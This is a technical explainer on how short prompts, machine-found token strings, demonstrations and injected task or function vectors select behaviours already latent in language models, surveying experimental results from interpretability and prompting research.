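# Whether a short prompt can select a latent behaviour in a language model without specifying its output

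## What would it mean for a prompt to select a behaviour instead of specifying it?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, and people change the model's behaviour by changing the prompt, the text it has to continue. Small changes can have large effects. For example, a few words or examples in front of a sentence can make the same model translate it, summarise it or continue it as a story.

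One explanation is that such a prompt selects a latent behaviour, which is a way of responding that the weights already support but that the model does not show until something in the context triggers it. The prompt would then work like a shelf mark, which is enough to find a book in a library but contains none of its text. A prompt that specifies a behaviour contains instructions for producing it. Most real prompts do some of both, so it helps to start with a very simple task.

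*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of prompting a model to name a country's capital. An instruction describes the task, as in "Map a country to its capital city", and is followed by the query "Egypt". Demonstrations instead give examples, such as Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago, followed by the same query. The paper uses three examples, though two would be enough. One expects the model to answer "Cairo" in either case, although the two prompts share only the query.

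A third kind of prompt neither describes the task nor demonstrates it. *AutoPrompt* (2020) presents a program that searches a model's vocabulary for short strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) that bring out right answers. The main test model was BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. With five tokens chosen by the program between the country and the blank, BERT's top answer was the right capital 60.6% of the time, compared with 62.16% for the plain sentence "The capital of [X] is [Y]". The strings can look very odd, such as "famously includes the zoo influencing", which the program chose in a related test where a similar model had to pick out the capital from an accompanying sentence.

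### The machinery inside the model

A model splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result, and the stream's value at a given layer is the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

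Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: they read from the stream of one token and write to the stream of another, which is how the end of a prompt can come to reflect its beginning. Feed-forward networks process each position separately. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the sum for the last token as

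hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, mₗ is the feed-forward network's contribution and each aₗⱼ is the contribution of one attention head.

Some of a model's information about capitals seems to be stored in its feed-forward networks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They found that in tasks such as mapping Poland to Warsaw, a key part of the step from input to answer is a simple addition that the feed-forward networks typically make to the residual stream.

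Activation patching, one of the two main methods for finding which internal values cause a behaviour, copies a value from one run of the model into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark. The experiment does not test for information the two prompts share, such as that both are in English or ask for a location.

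The direction of copying matters too. If copying activations from a working prompt into a broken one brings the behaviour back, those activations were sufficient to restore it. Copying from the broken prompt into the working one tests whether they were necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, if a behaviour needs two components at once, damaging either one stops it, but repairing only one doesn't restore it when both are broken.

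The other method, steering, adds a vector to the model's activations instead of replacing them. To test for a capital-city vector, a researcher would give the model only the word "Egypt", add the vector at an intermediate layer, and check whether "Cairo" becomes the likely continuation.

### Four things a prompt may fix

A prompt can specify the exact output by including it, as "Repeat after me" prompts do. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran such prompts on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 it had never seen. The model reproduced both sets at the same rate, so its success did not show whether it had stored a passage.

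A prompt can also fix the output format, such as the answer's language, its length, or the use of a letter to answer a multiple-choice question. For example, "Answer in one word" fixes the length of the answer but not which word the model outputs.

A prompt can also fix the rule that relates output to input, as "Map a country to its capital city" does, and leave the model to find each answer. The rule and the particular answer can also be separate inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with Austin. When they suppressed the internal features that represented Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed a group of features they had labelled "say a capital", its completions were not capitals.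 This is one example, and the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but the model is in commercial use.

Finally, a prompt may determine only which learned behaviour the model uses. The machine-found strings may work this way. They contain no explicit rule, so an observer can tell that the model is following one only by looking at its answers.

Demonstrations are hard to classify as selecting or specifying a behaviour. Tokyo and Santiago are the capitals of Japan and Chile, but they are also the largest cities. The two examples therefore fix the format (one place name) and narrow down the rule, but they don't settle whether it is to name the capital or the largest city. For Egypt, Cairo would be correct under both rules. Only a country like Australia, where the two differ, would show which rule the model had applied. If it answered Canberra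 rather than Sydney, the examples alone would not explain that choice.

### How much information a prompt can carry

A short prompt can specify only a small part of a large input-output table. In a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token conveys at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, so five convey at most about 85. A table that maps each of 1,000 inputs to an arbitrary single token takes 1,000 × 17, or about 17,000 bits, to write down. Even if all five prompt tokens were used to store answers, they could specify only five entries. Across all five-token prompts, a fixed model can produce at most 2⁸⁵ different tables, out of about 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. When a five-token prompt elicits 1,000 correct answers, the mapping must have come mostly from the weights.

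Real answers are not arbitrary tokens, so the gap is smaller, but it remains. If every answer were one of 200 capital cities, each entry would need under 8 bits, and the whole table would still need about 7,600 bits. A regular rule, such as converting a word to upper case, can be stated in very few bits, but only a system that can already carry out the rule can use that statement.

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) provides a real example. It tested five-token cues on factual relations with up to 1,000 facts each. The models had a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, so each cue could carry about 78 bits. On OPT-1.3b, the larger model, machine-found cues averaged 46.1% accuracy, compared with 28.8% for human-written ones. The search chose its cues using other facts of the same kind, so a cue could contain some of that information, but no more than 78 bits. Another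 possible explanation is that a cue merely makes the most common answer more likely. *AutoPrompt* reports that its prompts often did this when the training data were unbalanced.

A short prompt can pick out a task from those the model already distinguishes, but it cannot convey just any task. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers prompts made of freely adjustable vectors, which are much more flexible than words, and proves that the number of input–output pairs such a prompt can reliably impose grows at most in proportion to its length. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat the prompt as a channel of limited capacity. In their example, patients report pain on a ten-point scale. Patients in somewhat different conditions give the same number, and a model that sees only the number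 cannot treat them differently, however much data it has.

The weights' share can also be estimated by experiment. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. They then define it for programs that may use a model's weights. The difference is the information that the weights contain about the task. Only the second quantity is practical to estimate, and only as an upper bound. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), not counting standard software libraries, brought the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly compressed prompts. As a check, they applied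 the same methods to OLMo3-7B with random weights, and the best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pre-training.

SmolLM3, a smaller pre-trained model, reached its best GSM8K result only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. So the weights may hold most of what a model needs to perform decently, while the final improvement takes a lot of added information.

Bits have another limitation as a measure here. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, scores a prompt by how much likelier it makes a given output. For a model that answers directly, the value of prompt p for output z is

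log₂ [ P(z | p) / P(z) ]

so a prompt worth b bits makes the output 2ᵇ times as likely. This is better than counting tokens, since a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt useless. But a prompt that contains a random string and gets the model to repeat it earns nearly the full value of the string. The score measures help, whether the prompt selected the output or spelled it out.

A long output from a short prompt does not prove that the model had stored that output. Cooper and colleagues used an automated search to find a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson. The prompt was shorter than the remark, which Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Ordinary English is fairly predictable to a language model, so a sentence of it takes far fewer bits to specify than a string of arbitrary tokens.

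### Three claims of different strength

This reference introduces three grades of claim about selection (weak, middle and strong) to avoid concluding too much from the information count. These grades are not standard terms in the literature.

The weak claim is that the weights supply most of what any prompt produces. The count supports this claim, but it is as true of plain instructions as of strange cues. "Map a country to its capital city" doesn't name any capitals, so the model has to get Cairo from its weights, just as it does after five nonsense tokens. Even when "Repeat after me" provides the words, the model relies on a learned general ability to copy. Because the claim is true of every prompt, it doesn't distinguish selecting a behaviour from specifying it.

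The middle claim describes a mechanism in which the prompt sets a compact internal state that switches on a learned function. This could be false even though the weak claim is true. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, point out that a model might in principle work directly from the demonstrations and the query together, without a separate summary of the task, for instance by looking for the example most similar to the query. Mguni and colleagues also divide the work into inferring a task and executing it, but they say the division can be purely conceptual, whereas the middle claim requires it to exist in the activations.

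The strong claim is that a cue can produce a behaviour that its words do not describe. This does not imply the middle claim, because a nonsense string might work through many scattered changes that no single state sums up. The middle claim does not imply the strong one either, since an instruction might act through a compact state and still describe the task well.

All three claims need a test on unseen inputs, with the answers absent from the prompt. *AutoPrompt* kept the facts used in its search out of the test set, and barred proper nouns and known answers from the cue. A search can otherwise produce a cue that contains a possible answer, such as "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which Kervadec and colleagues found for naming the continent a place belongs to.

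Testing the middle claim also requires a transplant. If a researcher takes an internal state from a prompt that sets the task and puts it into a prompt that does not, the model should perform the task on new inputs. Hendel and colleagues, who call this state a "task vector", used two helpful controls. They computed the state with a dummy query, so that it could not simply contain the answer to the real one, and they ran the same prompt without the transplant for comparison. The effect should also survive a change of format, because otherwise the state may encode only the format, such as "one word after an arrow". Most experiments of this sort use open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters, because outsiders can inspect and alter their activations. The results may not carry over to larger systems.

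The strong claim needs a cue whose meaning does not reveal the behaviour, and such a cue is hard to find. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put a made-up web address, www.factquizmaster.com, in front of science questions. The address does not explain or demonstrate the task, but the words "fact" and "quiz" hint at it. Across the benchmarks, such addresses improved the performance of a model whose training had included web addresses but made little difference to a standard model, which suggests that the effect of such a cue depends on what the model learned to associate with it during training.

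Nonsense strings can still contain clues to the output, so they are a less clean test than they look. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that many ordinary prompts have counterparts that people cannot understand but that elicit similar behaviour. But the string *AutoPrompt* produced for the position an athlete plays contained "striker", "baseman" and "defensive". Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found that the last token of such prompts is often intelligible and strongly affects the output, and that human experts can reliably identify in retrospect which tokens mattered most.

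Even a truly opaque cue would not settle the middle claim. Kervadec and colleagues compared which feed-forward units different prompts activated for the same task. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between activated units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type, but only 13 to 26 between human and machine-made prompts. The gap was smaller in the larger of their two models, but neither had more than 1.3 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether it would close in larger models.

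## Must a prompt's words describe the task for it to work?

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that GPT-3 often learns nothing new from the examples in a few-shot prompt, and that the examples mainly help it locate a task it can already do. They disagreed with describing this as learning, as OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 did in its title, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners".

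Their test case was French-to-English translation, since a handful of sentence pairs can't teach a model French. They gave the model only the word "French", a colon and the sentence, then "English" and another colon. On Curie, the larger of the two GPT-3 versions they tried, this prompt scored 33.3 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. OpenAI's prompt format scored 27.9 with ten examples. Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a story to continue. With ten examples the score was 33.4, almost the same as with none.

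This evidence is thin because it covers a single task. On the smaller version, Babbage, the ten-example prompt scored higher, 25.1 to 23.5. OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 examples for a model that was probably Curie, higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell obtained. The experiment suggests that a model can produce a whole class of responses (English translations) without examples. It doesn't show that a model can do so without a description, because the colon prompt names both languages and so describes the task about as well as an instruction would.

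### Demonstrations with wrong labels

A normal prompt for judging film reviews pairs each example review with its correct label, such as "positive" or "negative". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues kept the reviews but replaced the labels with ones drawn at random from the same set. If the model were working out the task from the pairs, its accuracy should have fallen sharply.

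"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" tested whether the demonstrations in a prompt need correct labels, and found that replacing them with random labels mostly did little harm. The tests covered six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters and 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Each model was run in two ways, "direct", which measures how likely each label is given the text, and "channel", which measures how likely the text is given each label. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all of the twelve resulting set-ups. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

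Other changes did more damage:

- Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere cost 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they examined.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost the direct set-ups 5 to 16 points, but the channel set-ups at most 2.
- Removing the pairing, by listing only texts or only labels, left the model about as badly off as with no demonstrations, or worse.

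The demonstrations helped by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed, and how the two fitted together. They affected a class of responses, since the model judged texts it had not seen. But reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" still indicate the right rule, even when half the labels are wrong and the prompt therefore contains a false one.

The averages also hide some weaknesses. Three of the direct set-ups did no better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets, so bad labels could hardly lower their scores. On a financial news dataset, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by nearly 14 points.

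Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model *can* learn from demonstrations, because they contain no consistent rule to learn. Reversed labels do contain one, so if every good review is labelled "negative", a model that follows the examples should start giving reversed answers. Min and colleagues tried demonstrations with only wrong labels, which amounts to a reversal in a two-label task. MetaICL, a 774-million-parameter model with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

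*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that small models tended to ignore reversed labels in the prompt, while large ones could follow them despite the words' usual meaning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, and that models can learn new labelling rules but struggle to fully overcome preferences from training. Researchers now distinguish task recognition from task learning, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) attributes them to different attention heads. The claim that demonstrations *only* locate a known task is therefore too strong, though it fits many of the 2022 results.

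### Instructions that describe the wrong task

If demonstrations can work with false content, perhaps instructions can too. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* using textual entailment, the task of judging whether one passage implies another. They wrote more than 30 templates. Some contained the right question ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Others contained a misleading question, such as whether the passage was sports news, or an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes. "Null" templates had no added text.

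Irrelevant templates worked about as well as proper instructions in almost every comparison, and misleading templates sometimes did too. Null templates were usually far worse. With 16 demonstrations in its prompt, GPT-3 did not perform reliably differently on proper, irrelevant and misleading templates.

For most of the other models, however, "few-shot" meant adjusting the weights on 4 to 256 examples. During that adjustment, a model can learn the role of an arbitrary marker, such as a sentence about bonito flakes. The zero-shot results, which come mainly from T0, are better evidence of selection. T0 is a family of models trained to follow instructions on over 60 datasets, none of them about entailment. T0++, the version with the most such training, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two passages. All the passages were grammatical,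 so a model that answered the grammar question would have scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% with a complaint about Middle English inflections in the same position.

One objection is that an instruction-tuned model may ignore a bad instruction and guess the task from the input, because two related passages with a question between them look much like an entailment problem. Webson and Pavlick reply that such a model would do equally well with every prompt, but null templates and at least some misleading ones lowered performance. T0++ did better on average with proper instructions than with any other category of prompt.

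The reply shows that the added text has some effect, but the model could still be guessing, perhaps helped by a question mark and a break between the passages, whatever the question says. The answer words also gave it a strong hint, because the test only compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, usually "yes" and "no". When the researchers swapped these two words for ALBERT, a 235-million-parameter model, median accuracy after 32 training examples differed by 22.2 points, far more than it did between categories of instruction. The smaller version of T0 also learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

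The behaviour is again a response class, because the model judged many different pairs of passages. But the grammar question probably didn't select it. The passages and answer words together were enough to identify the task, and the instruction could be wrong without hurting performance much.

### A phrase whose meaning does matter

The best-known short cue of this period is "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) placed it after each question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then fed the reasoning back with a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to extract the answer. The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, the cue raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%.

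They also tried 15 other phrases on the same problems, using Webson and Pavlick's idea of instructive, misleading and irrelevant wording. A selection shows how much the choice mattered:

| Phrase after the question | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
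| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| *(no phrase)* | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

No irrelevant phrase worked better than having no phrase. The entailment result was the opposite, probably because the model only had to answer with one of two words and the input already suggested the task. To solve the arithmetic problems, the model had to switch from giving a bare number to writing out a worked solution, and nothing in the question indicated that it should.

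The prompt "First," worked almost as well as the full sentence, though it doesn't describe reasoning or mention arithmetic. Worked solutions often begin this way. Because a language model continues text, a cue can bring out a behaviour by supplying its opening words rather than describing it, though a reader could still guess what was likely to follow.

The phrase also helped with other tasks, raising accuracy from 0.2% to 57.6% when the model had to join the last letters of four names. It brought out a general way of responding without containing any of the answers. But accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Smaller models gained little from writing out their reasoning. This fits the idea of a latent behaviour, because the same words don't help a model whose weights don't support the steps.

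### Sensitivity to wording

The arithmetic results are an example of prompt sensitivity, the tendency of models to respond differently to prompts that a person would consider nearly equivalent. "Let's think step by step" and "Let's think" differ by 21 points. Similarly, Webson and Pavlick found that "agree" and "disagree" did much worse as answer words than "yes" and "no". Such large differences don't fit the idea that the model extracts the meaning of an instruction and discards the wording. They also make it risky to judge a kind of prompt from one example, because a different irrelevant sentence might have done better or worse.

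Sensitivity alone doesn't show that a prompt selects anything, because outputs might change in no particular direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, set up measures that separate the two. In their entailment test, the model sees the same pair of sentences under four prompts: a neutral one and three that direct attention to support, contradiction or missing information. One measure is the share of pairs that get different labels under different prompts. Another asks whether a prompt moves answers towards the label it emphasises:

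shift(c) = P(answer is c | prompt emphasising c) − P(answer is c | neutral prompt)

A positive value means that the prompt makes its own label more common. The model may not be more accurate, so the researchers also checked how many of the pairs that truly belonged to that label were identified by the model. They report that prompts changed labels and the choice of evidence, and that the effects differed in direction and size.

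These models were newer than GPT-3 or T0 but still small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts also named the relation to look for, so the study can't show what happens when a cue's words don't describe its effect. The percentages from the 2021 and 2022 experiments are best treated as results about the models of that time. Models with much more training in following instructions may respond quite differently to a misleading question, answering either the question as asked or the one the user probably meant.

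### Prompts that resemble unrelated text

When a prompt consists of freely adjustable vectors instead of words, researchers can look up the nearest vocabulary word to each one. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether those nearest words reveal what the prompt does. They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on five classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, while pulling each prompt towards an unrelated text. The quantity they minimised was

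task loss + γ · ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

where p is the learned prompt, E(t) is the set of vectors for the tokens of the chosen text, L is the prompt's length and γ sets how strongly the text pulls. There were 62 texts, made up of instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large collection.

Prompts pulled towards a chosen text were only slightly less accurate than freely trained ones, with an average relative loss of between 0.6% and 2.3%, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the words nearest to the prompt matched the chosen text almost completely. For example, one prompt for sorting news by topic read as an instruction to combine two facts and draw a conclusion, and it was right 89.2% of the time. Another prompt, for judging reviews, read as a line of computer code. Prompts pulled towards a correct description of their task did no better than those pulled towards unrelated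 texts.

This result doesn't imply that typing the line of code would make GPT-2 judge reviews. The model received only vectors near those words, and infinitely many other vectors lie near each word's vector. Training for 2,000 steps on labelled examples had also put information about the task into the vectors. The cues do control a response class on new inputs, but some of that control may come from this information. The nearest words to a learned prompt are therefore not a reliable description of what it does.

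Unreadable strings of real tokens avoid this problem, since the model does receive what the researcher sees. Melamed and McCabe paired 100 ordinary requests with such strings and measured how closely each string reproduced the effect of the original. If p* is the original prompt, p is the string and d is a response sampled under p*, the distance between them is

d(p*‖p) = E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

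which is zero when both prompts make every response equally likely. For "Describe the star formation process", one garbled string had a distance of 4.4 on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. A fluent question that GPT-4 had inferred from the responses, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a distance of 16.3. Being readable and on topic was not enough to reproduce the original effect.

But the strings still partly describe the task. The one for star formation contains "of stars" and "efect". A twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". The closest match in the main examples, at a distance of 1.6, kept the phrase "data model for a driver on a car" almost whole. This overlap is less surprising given that the search for most of these strings started from a readable guess by GPT-4.

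The strings also worked on models other than Vicuna, the one they came from. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 3 on how well they answered the original request. Google's Gemini Pro received the top grade for 75 of the 100 strings, GPT-4 for 62, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Surviving words that all the models know are a simpler explanation for much of this transfer than an accident of Vicuna's weights, which would probably not carry over to other companies' models.

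The odd-looking parts do affect the output. Replacing a single token with a marker for an unknown word generally disturbed the unreadable strings more than the readable prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested this in more detail with 208 ten-token strings for Pythia-6.9B, an open model. They could shorten 73.2% of the strings without changing the output. They then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position and found that about three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output the same. Some tokens were fillers with hundreds of possible substitutes, while others could be replaced only by words of similar meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

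The influential last token often led naturally into the first word of the output, much as "First," did in the arithmetic prompts.

Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for strings that each produced one exact sentence. Melamed and McCabe's strings reproduced a range of possible answers, but only to a single request, and the string already contained that request's subject. Neither study shows a string selecting a rule that the model then applies to new inputs.

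### Numbers that change a favourite animal

A number is the cue with the least visible connection to its effect. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, an open chat model, "You love the number 23" and asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. A similar sentence about 087 moved "owl", which started at 1%, into the five most likely answers. The method worked for 12 of the 18 animals they tried.

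The researchers had found the numbers by running the process in reverse. They told the model to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the most probable number among the very unlikely answers. Their explanation is that the model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but its hidden state has only thousands of dimensions, so the directions that represent different tokens must overlap. If "owl" and "087" overlap, raising the probability of one would also raise the probability of the other. The researchers call such tokens "entangled".

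This result comes closer to the strong claim than any other here, because nothing about 23 suggests a cat. But the effect is on one token. The question already asks for an animal and the prompt already mentions loving something, so the class of response is fixed without the number. The number only changes which animal is most likely.

The explanation is also in doubt. A post on the forum LessWrong, *was it owl a dream*, tracked the scores of animal names and their supposedly entangled numbers through the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model. When the prompt expressed love for an animal, the advantage of the animal's name grew from layer to layer, while the numbers' advantage barely changed. In the original team's published data, the scores of all numbers also tended to rise or fall together for a given animal, so picking the number with the largest rise might be picking noise. The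 post reports one night's work, and its author calls the results inconclusive. A reader suggested that 087 might look like "OWL" written in digits, in which case the cue would have meaning.

Zur and colleagues proposed entanglement to explain subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference by training on number lists the other model wrote. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that this transfer doesn't need entanglement across the vocabulary, and traced it to rare points where models with different preferences would choose different tokens. That result concerns training, so it doesn't explain the jump from 1% to 90%. The prompting experiment measured only the probability of the animal's name, so it didn't test whether a model that "loves" 23 would also write about cats differently.

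## How can a prompt's effect be captured in one internal vector?

Most of the experiments above tested the middle claim only indirectly, by changing a prompt and recording the answers. If a model answers "slow" after "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it may have condensed the demonstrations into an internal state that amounts to "give the opposite", or it may still be comparing "fast" with "hot" and "big". Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by transplanting the state into another run of the model.

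Two research groups ran such tests independently in 2023. Hendel and colleagues used a whole hidden state, while Todd and colleagues used the summed output of a few attention heads. Both groups included antonym tasks, which are a useful example because a model can't copy the opposite of a new word from the prompt.

### Replacing the demonstrations with a hidden state

Hendel and colleagues treat few-shot prompting as two steps. A learning step A compresses the demonstrations S into a task vector θ, and an application step f uses that vector to answer the query x:

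T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

where T([S, x]) is the model's output for the full prompt. This is a hypothesis, since every layer can normally read both the demonstrations and the query.

If the division exists, a natural place for it is the arrow after the query. Up to some layer L, the arrow's hidden state would gather information about the task, and the remaining layers would apply it. For antonyms, the test runs as follows:

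1. Give the model the demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "hot → cold, big → small, tall →".
2. Save the hidden state of the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Start a new run that contains only "fast →".
4. At layer L, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "slow", it has performed the task without access to the demonstrations. Without the dummy query, the first L layers of the saved run might already have computed "slow". The researchers tried blocking the model's attention to the query instead, but this worked poorly.

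The best layer, L, isn't known in advance, so it was chosen by testing different layers on a separate set of examples. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all three LLaMA models tested, which had 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

The test covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, including changing the case of a letter, translating a word and naming a capital. With the vector, seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept about 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy, compared with 10–20% without it. On antonyms, LLaMA 13B was right 19% of the time when given only a word and an arrow, 74% with the vector and 80% with the demonstrations.

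The averages combine very different cases. GPT-J already gave the right antonym 43% of the time from the word and arrow alone, so reaching 68% with the vector was a gain of 25 points. LLaMA 30B picked the first item in a list 96% of the time without demonstrations or the vector, so there was almost no room for improvement. In Pythia 2.8B, accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation was only 26% with the vector, compared with 76% with demonstrations.

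The vectors seem to depend more on the task than on the particular examples. For each task, the researchers made 50 vectors in LLaMA 7B from different demonstrations and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks.

In normal use the demonstrations stay in the prompt, and the later layers might use them even if the vector would be enough. To test this, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations for one task in place and injected the vector for another. With past-tense demonstrations, such as "go → went", the model was right 96% of the time. When they injected the vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time. The switch was less complete with letters. The model named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 92% of the time, and when they injected the vector for upper case, it converted letters to upper case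 correctly 77% of the time.

They conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector. But the overwriting also erases any information about the original task already stored at the arrow, so the experiment shows only that the demonstrations have little influence after layer L. It covers just three pairs of tasks.

A hidden state can also be turned into a list of words by treating it as if it came from the last layer and reading off the most probable tokens. In LLaMA 13B, the French-to-English vector gave "English" and "translate", and the previous-letter vector gave "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words was in the prompt. The same lists also included apparently unrelated words, such as "Mason" and "Stuart", so they do not show that the vector contains a description of the task. In other models, the task words were mostly missing. GPT-J's vector for capitals gave mainly place names,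 and Pythia 12B's gave mainly single letters.

### Building the vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar method. They averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the result to GPT-J's state at layer 12 as it processed a new word. The model then produced antonyms 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task information.

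They needed prompts in which this information was missing, so they shuffled the labels. An antonym prompt might become "hot → small, big → dry, wet → cold, fast →", in which the pairs no longer show opposites. They then ran the model on the broken prompt but replaced the output of one head with that head's average output over working antonym prompts. The causal indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

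CIE(a | p̃) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

where a is the head's output, ā is its average over working prompts, p̃ is the broken prompt, and f(…)[y] is the probability the model gives to the correct answer y. If replacing one head raised the probability of "slow" from 10% to 16%, for instance, its effect on that prompt would be 0.06.

They averaged this effect over all tasks and broken prompts, then kept the highest-ranked heads. For GPT-J they kept 10 of 448, and for Llama 2 70B they kept 100 of 5,120. In GPT-J, these heads mostly attend to the demonstrated answers, such as "cold" and "small". The function vector for a task t is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

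vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the chosen heads

The same heads serve for every task, and only their average outputs differ.

The researchers added each vector about a third of the way through the model and averaged the results over six tasks, including antonyms. With no demonstrations in the prompt, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding the averaged hidden state instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%. The tests included only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so these accuracies measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores.

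On prompts with shuffled labels, the two models started much higher, at 39.1% and 52.3%, as one would expect from Min and colleagues' results with random labels. The vectors raised these scores to 90.8% and 96.5%.

The antonym vector also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences. The researchers put a word in place of x, added the vector at the last token and at each token GPT-J generated, and checked whether the antonym appeared within five tokens. Three of their five sentences show the effect:

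| Text before the answer | GPT-J alone | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence should be completed with a synonym, but the model gave an antonym about half the time. The demonstrations for the English-to-French vector contained only single words, yet with this vector the model sometimes translated the whole sentence after completing the word. These sentences look nothing like the original prompts, but separate tests are needed to determine how far such vectors depend on format.

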